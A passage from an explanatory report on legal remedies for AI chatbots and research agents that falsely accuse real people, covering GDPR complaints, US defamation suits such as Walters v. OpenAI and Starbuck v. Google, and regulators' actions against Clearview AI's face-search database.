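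It is unclear where the true details came from, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*. Some may have been correct by chance, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities. Among the millions of people who type their own names into ChatGPT, a few will get an invented story that happens to fit. Wherever the correct details came from, they would make the rest believable to a neighbour. Holmen was most frightened that "someone could read this output and believe it is true".

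On 20 March 2025 noyb, an Austrian group that brings privacy complaints on people's behalf, took the case to Norway's data protection authority. It relied on the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct wrong data without delay. Articles 16 and 17 give individuals rights to correction and, with exceptions, to erasure. Unlike someone suing for defamation, Holmen did not need to show that anyone else had read the answer or that it had caused him any loss.

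noyb asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the false output, adjust the model and stop processing Holmen's data in the meantime, and it suggested a fine. Such a fine can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*. Holmen had already written to OpenAI himself and received a standard reply. In public, OpenAI answered that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, which had since gained web search.

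The new version stopped calling Holmen a murderer, as noyb acknowledges in *AI hallucinations* (2025), but noyb's lawyers object that the false story may remain in the model. In an earlier case, about a public figure's wrong date of birth, OpenAI had told noyb that it could not correct the data and could only block it for certain prompts. Blocking is a crude remedy because it can also affect other people with the same name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to print certain names, no matter whom they referred to.

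OpenAI warns users that output may not accurately reflect real people, and noyb treats this as an admission that the model cannot comply with the accuracy principle. That goes a little far, since the GDPR requires reasonable steps, not perfection. A regulator would have to decide which steps are reasonable for a system that can produce text about anyone, and might also have to decide whether an invented claim of murder is personal data at all. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether the text appears factual or fictional. Holmen's case is easy under that test because the output gave his full name and read like a news summary.

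### A complaint that moved to Ireland

About half of noyb's complaint concerns which country should decide it. OpenAI has an office in Dublin, and the location of a company's European headquarters normally determines which regulator takes the lead. noyb called the Dublin office a formality, having found only 22 employees on LinkedIn, most of them in sales or customer support. It directed the complaint at the American company, but this failed to keep the case away from Ireland, whose Data Protection Commission was the lead authority by 30 June 2025. noyb still listed the case as pending in late November 2026.

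Holmen also lacks a useful precedent. Ireland's Data Protection Commission closed another complaint about OpenAI, from the Netherlands, in May 2025. Its *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) treats that complaint as withdrawn, so there was no ruling. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, and Chiara (2025) lists the accuracy principle among the provisions the regulator found OpenAI had broken. A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine*, the judge's reasons do not address the alleged violations.

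Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the Italian decision as the only final one in Europe about ChatGPT's launch. It also credits regulators with obtaining changes even though no fine survived. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban in 2023, OpenAI had published a privacy notice and let people object to the use of their data in training. Those changes help people keep data out of a model, but they do little for Holmen because the crime in his complaint was not in anyone's data.

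### Five ways to accuse the wrong person

A language model generates text by predicting likely words, not by looking up a stored file on a person. When a name is unfamiliar, it may produce something that merely sounds right. This is probably what happened to Holmen. Private people named in full in the news are often there because of an accident or a crime, which may help explain why the model invented a crime.

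False accusations can also come from real records about someone else. In 2023 Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator in Maryland, sued Microsoft because its Bing search engine had combined his biography with the conviction of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to wage war against the United States. A judge sent the case to arbitration. The Munich injunction against Google arose from a similar mistake about companies. Google suggested adding the word "scam" to searches for a publisher's name, and people who searched that way read that the firm was "known for dubious business practices", according to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* in the newsletter *The Batch*.

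Sometimes the model links a person to a real crime but gets their role wrong. Martin Bernklau, who reported on trials in the German city of Tübingen for many years, asked Microsoft's Copilot about himself in 2024. It described him as a child abuser, an escaped psychiatric patient and a swindler, apparently drawing on cases he had covered. It also gave his address and telephone number. In 2023, ChatGPT wrongly described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as having gone to prison for bribery in a scandal he had helped to expose.

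A model may also accurately repeat a source that is wrong. The attack on Scott Shambaugh could spread this way, but false claims can also spread from sources that aren't hostile. In 2023 ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment allegation against the American law professor Jonathan Turley and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. After Turley wrote a column denying the allegation, Bing's chatbot repeated it and cited his column as one of its sources.

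In the last route, an agent draws a wrong conclusion from true facts, as when one of the December dossiers accused a volunteer of inflating their achievements. An agent with accurate information about Laura Brandt's unpaid rent and her fundraising page for the kidney ward might suggest that she kept some of the donations, even though none of its sources contain that accusation.

Web search affects these errors differently.

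| Origin of the accusation | Effect of web search |
|---|---|
| Invention from the model's memory | Falls when there are pages about the subject, but can return when a page won't open |
| Two people with one name | Remains, because a search returns pages about both |
| A reporter or witness taken for the culprit | Remains, and may get worse for people whose names appear beside many crimes |
| A false source | Can increase, because the model now repeats what it has just read |
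| A wrong inference from true facts | Remains, and more facts allow more inferences |

This assessment rests on individual cases and on how the systems work, so it does not estimate how often false accusations occur. But Bing and Copilot were both searching the web when they generated false accusations against Battle, Turley and Bernklau. OpenAI's reply about Holmen therefore answers his problem well but most of the others poorly.

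### What an American plaintiff has to prove

In the United States, people accused by a chatbot have mostly turned to defamation law, which varies by state. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists five elements of defamation under Delaware law. The statement must be defamatory, meaning damaging to reputation, and it must refer to the plaintiff. The defendant must have published it to at least one third party, who must have understood that it was defamatory. The plaintiff must also have suffered injury, though for some grave accusations Delaware does not require proof of a specific financial loss.

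The plaintiff must also show fault. A private person usually has to prove at least negligence, a lack of reasonable care. Under the rule from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The term has little to do with spite. Proof of actual malice must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

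These rules depend on the author's state of mind. Courts do not recognize a model as having one, and the people who built it have usually never seen the disputed sentence. Much of the argument in the lawsuits is about whose knowledge counts and when they must have had it.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, brought the suit that tested these rules most fully. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT first said it could not open the link he gave it, but after further requests it produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. The real lawsuit contained no such accusation. The ABA Journal reports that Riehl found this out within about an hour and a half and never published the claim.

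Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, let the case proceed in January 2024. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*, she gave no detailed reasons. On 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three grounds, each sufficient to defeat Walters's claim.

She held first that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output to state "actual facts". Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had read repeated warnings. The training data for the version he used also ended before the lawsuit, so it could not have covered the case. Goldman adds in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl was unusually well informed because he sat on the foundation's board.

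Walters also failed to prove fault. He presented no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done, and argued instead that OpenAI was negligent because it had released ChatGPT knowing that it would make things up. Cason replied that this would make a developer liable for every error however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. Her objection to that argument is sound, but a plaintiff could make a narrower one by presenting evidence that a careful developer would, for example, stop a model from accusing a named person of a crime when it has no source.

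The judge classed Walters as a public figure, partly because his programme drew 1.2 million listeners in each 15-minute period, so he also had to prove actual malice. An expert for OpenAI testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry, and Walters did not rebut this. Goldman, a law professor, sees a problem with judging OpenAI by industry standards that it largely sets itself.

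Walters had admitted under oath that he had suffered no damages. He could not claim punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

Goldman thinks, with good reason, that Walters should never have brought such a weak case. That weakness makes the ruling less useful to other developers, because few of them will be able to show that the claim's only reader disbelieved it and that the plaintiff concedes he was unharmed. The ruling also comes from a county trial court, so it does not bind judges elsewhere.

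### Starbuck, Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, has had more success. In April 2025 he sued Meta because its assistant had falsely linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled in August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. Neither side published the financial terms, and the settlement did not resolve any legal questions.

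He then sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements its AI products produced between 14 August and 17 October that year. According to his complaint, they included accusations of rape, a conviction for assault, a shooting and the abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist. Brittain (2025) reports in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* that Google argued Starbuck had deliberately misused the tools to make them hallucinate and could not name one person who had been misled. Google did not contend that any of the accusations were true.

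On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. At that stage a Delaware judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly win, so she did not decide whether Google had done anything wrong. Her opinion still shows which facts could make such a case strong or weak.

The most important difference from *Walters* is timing. Starbuck had complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared. In *Walters*, nobody at OpenAI had reason to expect the false summary. If Google's staff knew what its AI was producing about Starbuck and could have stopped it, he might prove actual malice. He still has to show that the people responsible for the output had that knowledge. Adams had not seen the letters, so she could not tell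 which falsehoods they listed.

Starbuck's evidence that anyone read the claims is mixed. Two people approached him in 2025 about things that Google's AI had told them, and Adams accepted this as enough to allege publication of those claims. Starbuck also relied on the AI's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust an AI whose other statements about him he called false. Adams would not rule out that the figure was correct, but it is probably a hallucination, since a chatbot does not normally have access to a count of other people's conversations. The AI's "admission" that Google had deliberately engineered it to harm him is probably a hallucination too. Both allegations got him past this stage, but neither is likely to hold up once Google's records are examined.

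### A solar company that lost customers

The strongest evidence of harm comes from a company, the Minnesota solar contractor Wolf River Electric. In late 2024, its salespeople noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had searched for the company on Google and read that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the government had never sued the company. Wolf River sued Google on 11 March 2025, and Google had the case moved to federal court.

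Wolf River alleges that Google's AI Overview cited several sources and that none of them contained the accusation. Its customers believed the accusation and acted on it, so the company can point to particular lost contracts, which Walters could not. If the court treats Wolf River as a private plaintiff, it may also need to prove only negligence. But a company has no rights under data protection laws like the GDPR, which protect living people. Four of Wolf River's officers joined the suit because some of the overviews also named them.

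An individual would often find such proof harder to get. A customer who cancels a contract may explain why, but a school that doesn't invite Laura to an interview will rarely tell her what it read about her.

### Does a general warning protect the developer?

OpenAI warns users in its terms not to rely on its output as a sole source of truth, and AEI, an American think tank, argues that *Walters* rewards companies for being open about such problems. A reader who knows that a machine makes things up should trust it less. But Goldman points out that if the usual warnings are enough to defeat a claim, almost nobody can sue over a hallucination.

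But in *Walters*, Riehl had reasons beyond the warnings to doubt this particular answer. ChatGPT had said it could not open the document, and he knew that the lawsuit was too recent to be in its training data. A standing notice at the bottom of the screen appears with true and false answers alike, so it doesn't help the reader tell them apart. In *Starbuck*, Adams declined to consider Google's notices until there is evidence of what they contained and who saw them. She also wrote that Delaware law does not require the reader to have believed the statement.

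European authorities have been less receptive to the defence. In Munich, Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reports for Deutsche Welle that the judges rejected this argument on 28 May 2026 because the overview was a self-contained statement with no sign that it might be unreliable. Google said it would appeal. In 2024, a task force of EU privacy regulators had similarly called OpenAI's warnings about ChatGPT useful for transparency but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can't be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*.

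One practical reason to side with the sceptics is that a warning may slightly lower a reader's belief in a false claim without reducing the harm at all. Suppose a recruiter knows that 3 percent of an agent's statements are false, roughly the rate in the December dossiers, and then reads that Laura's travel agency left customers without refunds. He still has good reason to think the claim is probably true. Even if he thought it only 20 percent likely, he has four other candidates and could drop her to be safe.

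So a general warning should count as one fact among several, and as a weak one where the product is sold for research. More specific warnings, such as a note that a claim has no source or that two records may belong to different people, should carry more weight. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects the reasoning in *Walters* to become harder to defend as people come to rely on AI at work.

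### Does Section 230 cover what a model writes?

Because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, Americans can rarely sue a social network over a user's post. Under the statute, no online service counts as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider", meaning anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. Section 230 protection therefore depends on who created the accusation.

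The argument for immunity is that a model's words derive from text that other people wrote and from the user's request. Search engines already have this immunity when their software edits other people's text. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result placed a man's name directly after words about indecency with a child, which belonged to a different case on the same page. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google.

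The argument is weakest when the AI invents the accusation. No website or user had written that Walters embezzled money, so it is hard to name any source other than OpenAI's system. The argument is much stronger when an AI accurately summarizes a lie that someone else published. Mistaken identity falls between the two. Other people supplied every fact about both Battles, but the software created the accusation by combining them. *O'Kroley* helps a developer here, but Google had displayed fragments of an existing page in that case, while a model writes a new sentence asserting the connection. Courts often ask whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful, and a service that writes a sentence attributing one man's crime to another seems to have done so.

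Neither ruling settles the point, because neither company relied on Section 230 in the motions that the judges decided. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* lists OpenAI's grounds as the lack of a defamatory statement, of actual malice and of damages. Google disputed publication, actual malice and damages, and assumed for the purposes of its motion that an AI's output can be defamatory. Immunity would have been the quickest way to end the suits, so the omission suggests that the companies' lawyers doubted it would work, or feared a ruling against them that others could cite. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the legislators who wrote Section 230, have both said that it was not meant to cover text generated by AI.

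### From a chat answer to a report with sources

Most of what helped OpenAI against Walters is missing when an agent delivers a report. The agent reads pages that are only days old, so a cutoff date gives the reader no reason for suspicion. It also links to sources for its claims, and a client who paid for research will reasonably expect those sources to support them. If they do, the subject is better off than Holmen was, because anyone can check the claims. But links that don't support the claims make the report more dangerous than a chat answer without links, as Wolf River found. Adams noted that invented sources can support a finding of actual malice, so false citations could also hurt a developer in court.

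A defamation claim can look minor because the report may have only one reader. Tedone points out that a claimant in England and Wales must show serious harm to reputation, which is difficult when the only reader did not believe the statement. Serious harm is easier to show when a recruiter believes the statement and acts on it. A recruiter who passes the report on may also become liable, because passing on a defamatory report generally counts as publishing it again.

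Starbuck's case depends on letters that he could send because he had seen the falsehoods, but Laura might never see the recruiter's report. In Europe she could use the GDPR's right of access to request the data the recruiter holds on her, if she thought to do so. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has also begun to look at these products. *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), dated 4 December, describes its recent discussions with several global technology companies.

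An agent can leave much better evidence for a dispute than a chatbot can. Nobody can trace why ChatGPT included a pond in Trondheim in its false story about Holmen. An agent's log can show which pages it opened, whether any of them mentioned a second Laura Brandt, and whether it stated as fact something its notes had marked as doubtful. If the company kept the log, a plaintiff could use it to prove carelessness, which Walters could not do, and a careful developer could use it to show that the error came from the source.

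## Clearview AI and the law on collecting public data in bulk

A person whose dossier is accurate cannot sue for defamation, and a right to have errors corrected does not help her. In Europe, data protection law also restricts collecting the information, even when every fact is true and already on the web. Regulators have applied those limits most thoroughly to Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photographs from public websites and sells a service that searches them by face.

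### How the face search works

The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025) sets out evidence from Clearview's chief lawyer on how the system works. The company's programs visit public websites and copy the photographs they find. Other software discards pictures without faces and turns each remaining face into a long list of numbers, so that two photographs of the same person produce similar lists. Clearview keeps each picture with its web address, any caption, and the name and description on the social media profile it came from. By October 2022 the collection had passed 20 billion images and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day, a rate that would double it within nine months.

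A client, usually a police force or a security agency, uploads a photograph of someone it wants to identify. The system returns up to 120 pictures, the most similar first, with links to where they appeared. It rates similarity but does not estimate how likely a match is to be right. In November 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid over thefts in Louisiana, where detectives had relied on a Clearview match. Reid, who said he had never been to Louisiana, spent about six days in jail.

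The programs do not get past passwords. A website can also use a file to request that crawlers stay away, and Clearview's in-house crawler obeys the file if it excludes search engines. But Clearview also gets pictures from contractors whose crawlers ignore these files, so Laura Brandt's school could not keep her photograph out of the database just by adding one.

### What InquiryIQ would add

A match often gives the investigator a name or a profile, and the investigator then has to research the person separately. WIRED reported in September 2026 that Clearview was testing an AI assistant, InquiryIQ, for this research. According to Gulf News' *Clearview tests tool that can find possible addresses, employers, aliases, social accounts*, which retells the report, the assistant starts from face search results and searches the web for the person's possible aliases, employers, addresses, social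 media accounts and associates. It can also use names, locations and demographic details.

InquiryIQ is a prototype, unlike Clearview's established face search. Clearview says that it has not released the tool to police and that a human would have to verify what it finds. The company calls it an "analyst assistant" that spares investigators repetitive work and could leave a clearer record of how they learned something. The point about records is fair, since detectives who look through many web pages seldom note them all down.

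Two uncertain steps in a row make errors more likely. Suppose an investigator picks the right face nine times out of ten, and the assistant then picks the right person of that name nine times out of ten. About one dossier in five would describe a stranger or mix a stranger's life with the suspect's. The real rates are unknown. Human verification helps only if the reviewer doubts the result, and a long, coherent dossier makes doubt less likely. Reid went to jail even though Clearview tells police to treat a face match as a lead and not as proof.

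### Why a public photograph is still personal data

In May 2021, privacy groups filed complaints against Clearview in five European countries (Euronews, *European privacy groups challenge facial scan firm Clearview*, 2021). The company's basic defence was that it used only photographs anyone could see. This defence fails because the GDPR, like the older law in the Google case, covers personal data that are already public.

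Clearview therefore needed a lawful basis, of which the regulation offers six: consent, a contract, a legal duty, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests. The company had neither asked the people in the photographs nor signed anything with them, so legitimate interests was the only basis it could plausibly use. A controller that relies on it has to pass three tests:

1. It pursues a lawful and genuine interest. Making money can qualify, as the Court of Justice confirmed in 2024 in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold members' details to sponsors.
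2. It needs the data for that purpose and has no less intrusive way to achieve it.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own.

Clearview failed the balancing test. France's regulator, the CNIL, reasoned that people who put a photograph online do not expect a company to feed it into a face recognition system for the police. Very few of the people in the database are being sought by the police, and people can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password.

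Google also copies much of the web without asking, and European law tolerates it. But a search engine leads readers to pages that somebody chose to publish, and it has to consider requests to remove links. Clearview creates a measurement of the face that was not on any page, which lets a client find the name of a stranger in the street. Dossier agents fall somewhere between the two, because they read pages as a search engine does but can also produce inferences that nobody published.

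A controller that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person must also normally tell her within a month what it holds, where it came from and why. There is an exception if telling people would take disproportionate effort, but regulators read it narrowly. In 2019 Poland's regulator fined Bisnode about €220,000. The company had copied the details of more than six million people from public business registers but informed only the 90,000 or so whose e-mail addresses it had, arguing that letters to the rest would cost too much. More than 12,000 of those it informed objected. A Warsaw court later upheld the duty to inform people with active businesses but sent the amount of the fine back for reconsideration. A recruiter researching five candidates has a much weaker case for the exception than Bisnode had, because all five have supplied an e-mail address.

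A controller needs an additional justification to process sensitive data, which include data about health, religion, politics and sexuality, and biometric data used to identify someone. One justification is that the person "manifestly made public" the data. But posting a holiday picture does not publish a numerical template of the face in it, and often somebody else posted the picture. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that data can be sensitive indirectly, as when a spouse's name reveals sexual orientation. So the agent's conclusion that Laura has had a transplant probably counts as health data, although no page it read mentioned one.

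### Fines without payment

The main penalties against Clearview for breaking these rules add up to nearly €96 million in the EU alone.

| Country | Date of fine | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7,552,800 |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

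France added the €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it was obeying the first decision. noyb, the group behind Holmen's complaint, wrote in October 2025 that Clearview had ignored the EU rulings. The group filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, hoping that managers who travel to Europe would take a criminal case more seriously than a fine.

Clearview called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable because it had no office or customers in the EU. The regulators disagree about the law, but Clearview may well be right about enforcement. American courts generally don't enforce foreign governments' fines, and a European regulator can't seize assets outside Europe. The fines have probably had more effect on potential customers than on Clearview. A European police force that used the service would itself be breaking the law, and Sweden's regulator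 fined the Swedish police for doing so in 2021. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that build face databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the web.

### Does a face search monitor behaviour?

The GDPR applies to a company outside Europe if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. The United Kingdom's version contains the same rule. Clearview sells nothing to the people in its photographs, so the British case depends on the monitoring test.

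In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, fined Clearview and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. The ICO found that Clearview had broken the rules on lawful basis, sensitive data, notice, access, erasure, objection and automated decisions, and had not carried out an impact assessment. Clearview had already stopped serving British clients, who had run 721 searches during a trial that ended in March 2020. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal held that the ICO had no power to act. The tribunal accepted that Clearview's work related to monitoring, but thought that work for foreign police and security agencies fell outside the regulation.

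The Upper Tribunal overturned this in October 2025. It held that the exclusion for state activities covers what governments have reserved to themselves, and that a private supplier does not qualify for it merely because its work overlaps with theirs. It also read "monitoring" broadly. Automated collecting, sorting and storing can qualify if someone may later use the data to profile a person, even when no human is watching. A company's processing can also relate to monitoring that its clients carry out. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) describes the ruling as a win on three of four grounds. The judges sent the case back to the lower tribunal, which has yet to decide whether Clearview broke the rules.

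That hearing will have to wait for the Court of Appeal. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), a law firm's note from March, reports that Clearview had permission to appeal. The court heard the case from 19 to 21 October. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, explains how the arguments depend on each other, using a written submission by Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the regulator. Clearview loses if it monitors people in the UK itself. It also loses if its processing relates to its clients' monitoring, unless serving foreign states takes that processing outside the law. Privacy International says only a state can claim a state's protection. The court had published no judgment by early December.

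Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports Clearview's position that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. The first claim fits the ordinary meaning of monitoring, which suggests following someone over time. Collecting photographs does not do that until a client searches them. However, a successful search can return dozens of pictures of the same person from different years, with captions and links, and these may show where she went and with whom. If a police officer does this on purpose, it is hard to call it anything but monitoring. The Upper Tribunal's reading therefore seems more convincing than Clearview's for the client's search, but less convincing for the millions of faces that no one will ever look up.

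The claim about deletion is somewhat plausible. In January 2022 Clearview estimated that only 2 percent of its images carried data on where the photograph was taken. It therefore has no reliable way to identify UK residents, and might have to delete images of many other people to be sure of complying. That is a real burden, but it arises because Clearview collected faces without recording whose they were.

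InquiryIQ cannot settle a dispute about notices from 2022, but it would make Clearview's argument harder to repeat, because an assistant that lists a person's employers and associates is profiling by almost any definition. The ruling will also matter to makers of other agents. Under the broad reading, British law would probably cover an American company that sells dossiers and has no British office when it researches Laura. If the Court of Appeal requires repeated or active watching, the law might not cover a company that writes one report and deletes its notes. It would still cover a British recruiter who ordered the report.

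### A sister, a reporter and a recruiter

In January 2026 the ICO published a report on agentic AI, which gives an early view of the problems and is not formal guidance. The ICO says organizations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or build into their services. A model can't be a controller, because only people and organizations can legally hold that role. It is harder to divide responsibility among the firms involved, which may include the model's developer, the company that turned it into a product and the customer. Some will be processors, which handle data only on a controller's instructions. The ICO also warned against defining an agent's purpose so broadly that it covers almost anything, as "find out everything about Laura Brandt" does.

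The GDPR does not apply to what an individual does in a "purely personal or household activity", so the woman who lost touch with her half-brother can ask an agent to find him. She decides why the agent searches, as a controller would, but she has none of a controller's duties as long as she keeps the result to herself or her family. She would lose the exemption if she published the dossier. In 2003 the Court of Justice refused the exemption to Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about her colleagues on a web page, including that one woman had injured her foot. In 2014 the court also refused it to a man whose home security camera filmed the public street.

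The camera case leaves some doubt about whether compiling a file on a stranger at home counts as a personal activity, since that too reaches beyond the home, but most lawyers would probably say it does. The man searching for his former girlfriend might therefore fall outside data protection law, and she would have to rely on the law against stalking and harassment. The company that runs the agent gets no such exemption. Under the GDPR's preamble, the rules apply to those who provide the means for household processing. If the company chooses the sources, runs the searches and stores the dossier, it may be a controller for that part of the work and have to respect the half-brother's rights.

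A reporter who investigates a councillor has a different exemption. EU countries must reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and each does so in its own way. In the United Kingdom, a journalist can set aside most of the rules, including those on lawful basis, sensitive data and notice, if she is working towards publication and reasonably believes both that publishing would serve the public interest and that following the rule would be incompatible with her journalism. Having to tell the councillor within a month that an agent had searched his property records might well be incompatible with it. The rule on keeping data secure still applies, so she can't leave the dossier on an open server.

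The controller is usually the newspaper, or the reporter if she is freelance. The exemption covers the journalism but not the agent's supplier, which could not keep the councillor's dossier to sell to a lobbyist. Calling something journalism is also not always enough. A Finnish magazine published the taxable income of 1.2 million people, taken from tax records that Finnish law makes public. Finland's courts banned publication on that scale, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted the ban in 2017. The court distinguished giving journalists access to public records from reproducing those records in bulk. An outlet that had an agent write dossiers on every teacher in the country would face the same objection.

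The recruiting firm has no exemption. It decides to research Laura and chooses what to look for, so it is a controller, and a school that receives and uses the file becomes one too. The agent's supplier is normally a processor, but it becomes a controller if it uses the file for its own purposes, such as improving its product or filling a database. According to the ICO, Clearview was a controller from the start because it collected images of faces before any client asked for one.

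Checking Laura's degree can pass the legitimate interests test, particularly if the firm tells her first. Reading her race times and fundraising page probably fails the second test, because the firm doesn't need them to choose a deputy head. Information about the transplant would require a further justification, which a recruiter is unlikely to have. The firm should also consider the interests of her brother, who has not applied for a job. If the agent collects all of this before filtering it, it will have broken the rules even if the report leaves the material out. The practical solution is to restrict the search in advance, for instance to professional registers and pages that the candidate has listed.

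### Public information in American law

Most general privacy laws passed by American states exclude publicly available information. California's excludes government records that are lawfully open and material that a business reasonably believes the person or widely distributed media made public. If Laura lived in Sacramento, the planning register, the old newspaper item and her fundraising page would fall largely outside the law, and the recruiter would not need a reason to collect them. This approach reflects the First Amendment's strong protection for collecting and repeating true facts. It also benefits people such as small publishers and amateur historians, who do not need to run a balancing test before copying a public record.

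Its weakness is that it judges each fact separately, while an agent combines them. California partly addresses this. In 2022 its attorney general took the view that an inference about a person is personal information even if a business drew it entirely from public records. Under that view, a large business that recorded a suspected transplant would have to disclose the inference on request, but not the pages it came from. California also does not count biometric data as public if a business collected them without the person's knowledge.

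Congress has passed no law on facial recognition, according to GZERO Media's *Your face is all over the internet*, which lists biometric privacy laws in Illinois, Texas and Washington. Companies fear Illinois's 2008 law most. It requires a company to get a person's written consent before scanning the geometry of their face, and individuals can sue for $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one. The law does not count photographs as biometric identifiers, but courts have let people sue over measurements taken from photographs.

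That law has changed Clearview's conduct more than the European fines have. In May 2022, the company settled a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States. It also began to block pictures linked to Illinois, using location data, internet addresses and words such as "Chicago" in a web address. Because these measures depend on where a picture comes from rather than who is in it, someone from Chicago whose friend posted a picture from a beach in Florida would probably still be in the database.

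Money has been harder to get. Clearview could not afford the damages that the Illinois law allows, so in a separate class action the lawyers negotiated a settlement that gave the people in the photographs a 23 percent stake in the company's value. A federal appeals court threw out the settlement in July 2026. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that the judges wanted a representative of the nationwide group to agree before a court approved such "meager" benefits. According to *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say* (Bilyk, 2026), they also thought the deal served largely to preserve the lawyers' chance of a large payment. The deal was also awkward because the victims would have profited from more people using the database.

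None of this would stop an agent that reads text. An Illinois resident can sue a company that measures her face without consent, but the same law doesn't cover an agent that compiles her addresses, jobs and illnesses from web pages.

### The case for searching everyone

Clearview AI's *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (2026), published on 2 October 2026, announced that an operation with the National Child Protection Task Force, a nonprofit, had located 34 missing children and teenagers. Brodsky (2026), in *Dozens of missing Long Island children found during 3-day rescue operation*, confirms that they were found and reports that they were between 7 and 18 years old and had been missing for between a few days and a decade. Police found one 17-year-old in Manhattan with a known felon.

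It is less clear how much Clearview contributed. Forty agencies and organizations took part, and the local police commissioner credited cellphone tracking, social media and other tools. The task force examined 70 cases, and 31 remain open. The few left over are consistent with officials' remark that some of the people they located had refused to go home or were now adults. Most missing children in New York also turn up without a special operation, since police closed more than 10,000 such cases in the state in 2025. The announcement is therefore weak evidence for face search in particular, though it is good evidence that three days of concentrated work can find children whom routine work had missed.

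The International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children (ICMEC) quoted one of its officials crediting Clearview's technology with much of the success of an operation to identify child victims in Ecuador. ICMEC worked with Clearview on the operation, so it is not a neutral judge, but it knows the field. Kimery (2026) reports in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the US Bureau of Indian Affairs sought six face recognition accounts for missing-person investigations. In Florida, Andrew Conlyn's defence lawyer used Clearview to find the passer-by who had pulled Conlyn from the passenger seat of a crashed car, and prosecutors dropped a charge that he had killed a friend while driving it.

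Clearview's supporters can argue that such searches only work if the database covers everyone, because nobody knows in advance which child will go missing or who will witness a crash. This is a serious argument, and regulators who describe the database as mere surveillance for profit don't answer it. But it justifies searching for a particular child much better than it justifies letting a private company decide who else may search, for whom and under what safeguards. A public body could run these searches under a warrant and publish how often they failed. European law can allow this, and Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further and drops the balancing test for some purposes, including detecting crime and safeguarding children.

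A dossier agent is easier to justify here than a face database because it can look for one missing girl when her family or the police ask, without first storing the faces of billions of people. Finding her can still do harm. According to Brodsky, about half of the young people these operations find go missing again, and the police commissioner said that some have problems at home. An agent that reports a runaway's address directly to a parent could send her back to the person she ran from, which is a reason to report it first to someone trained to ask her why she left.

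## Dossiers on student protesters in the United States

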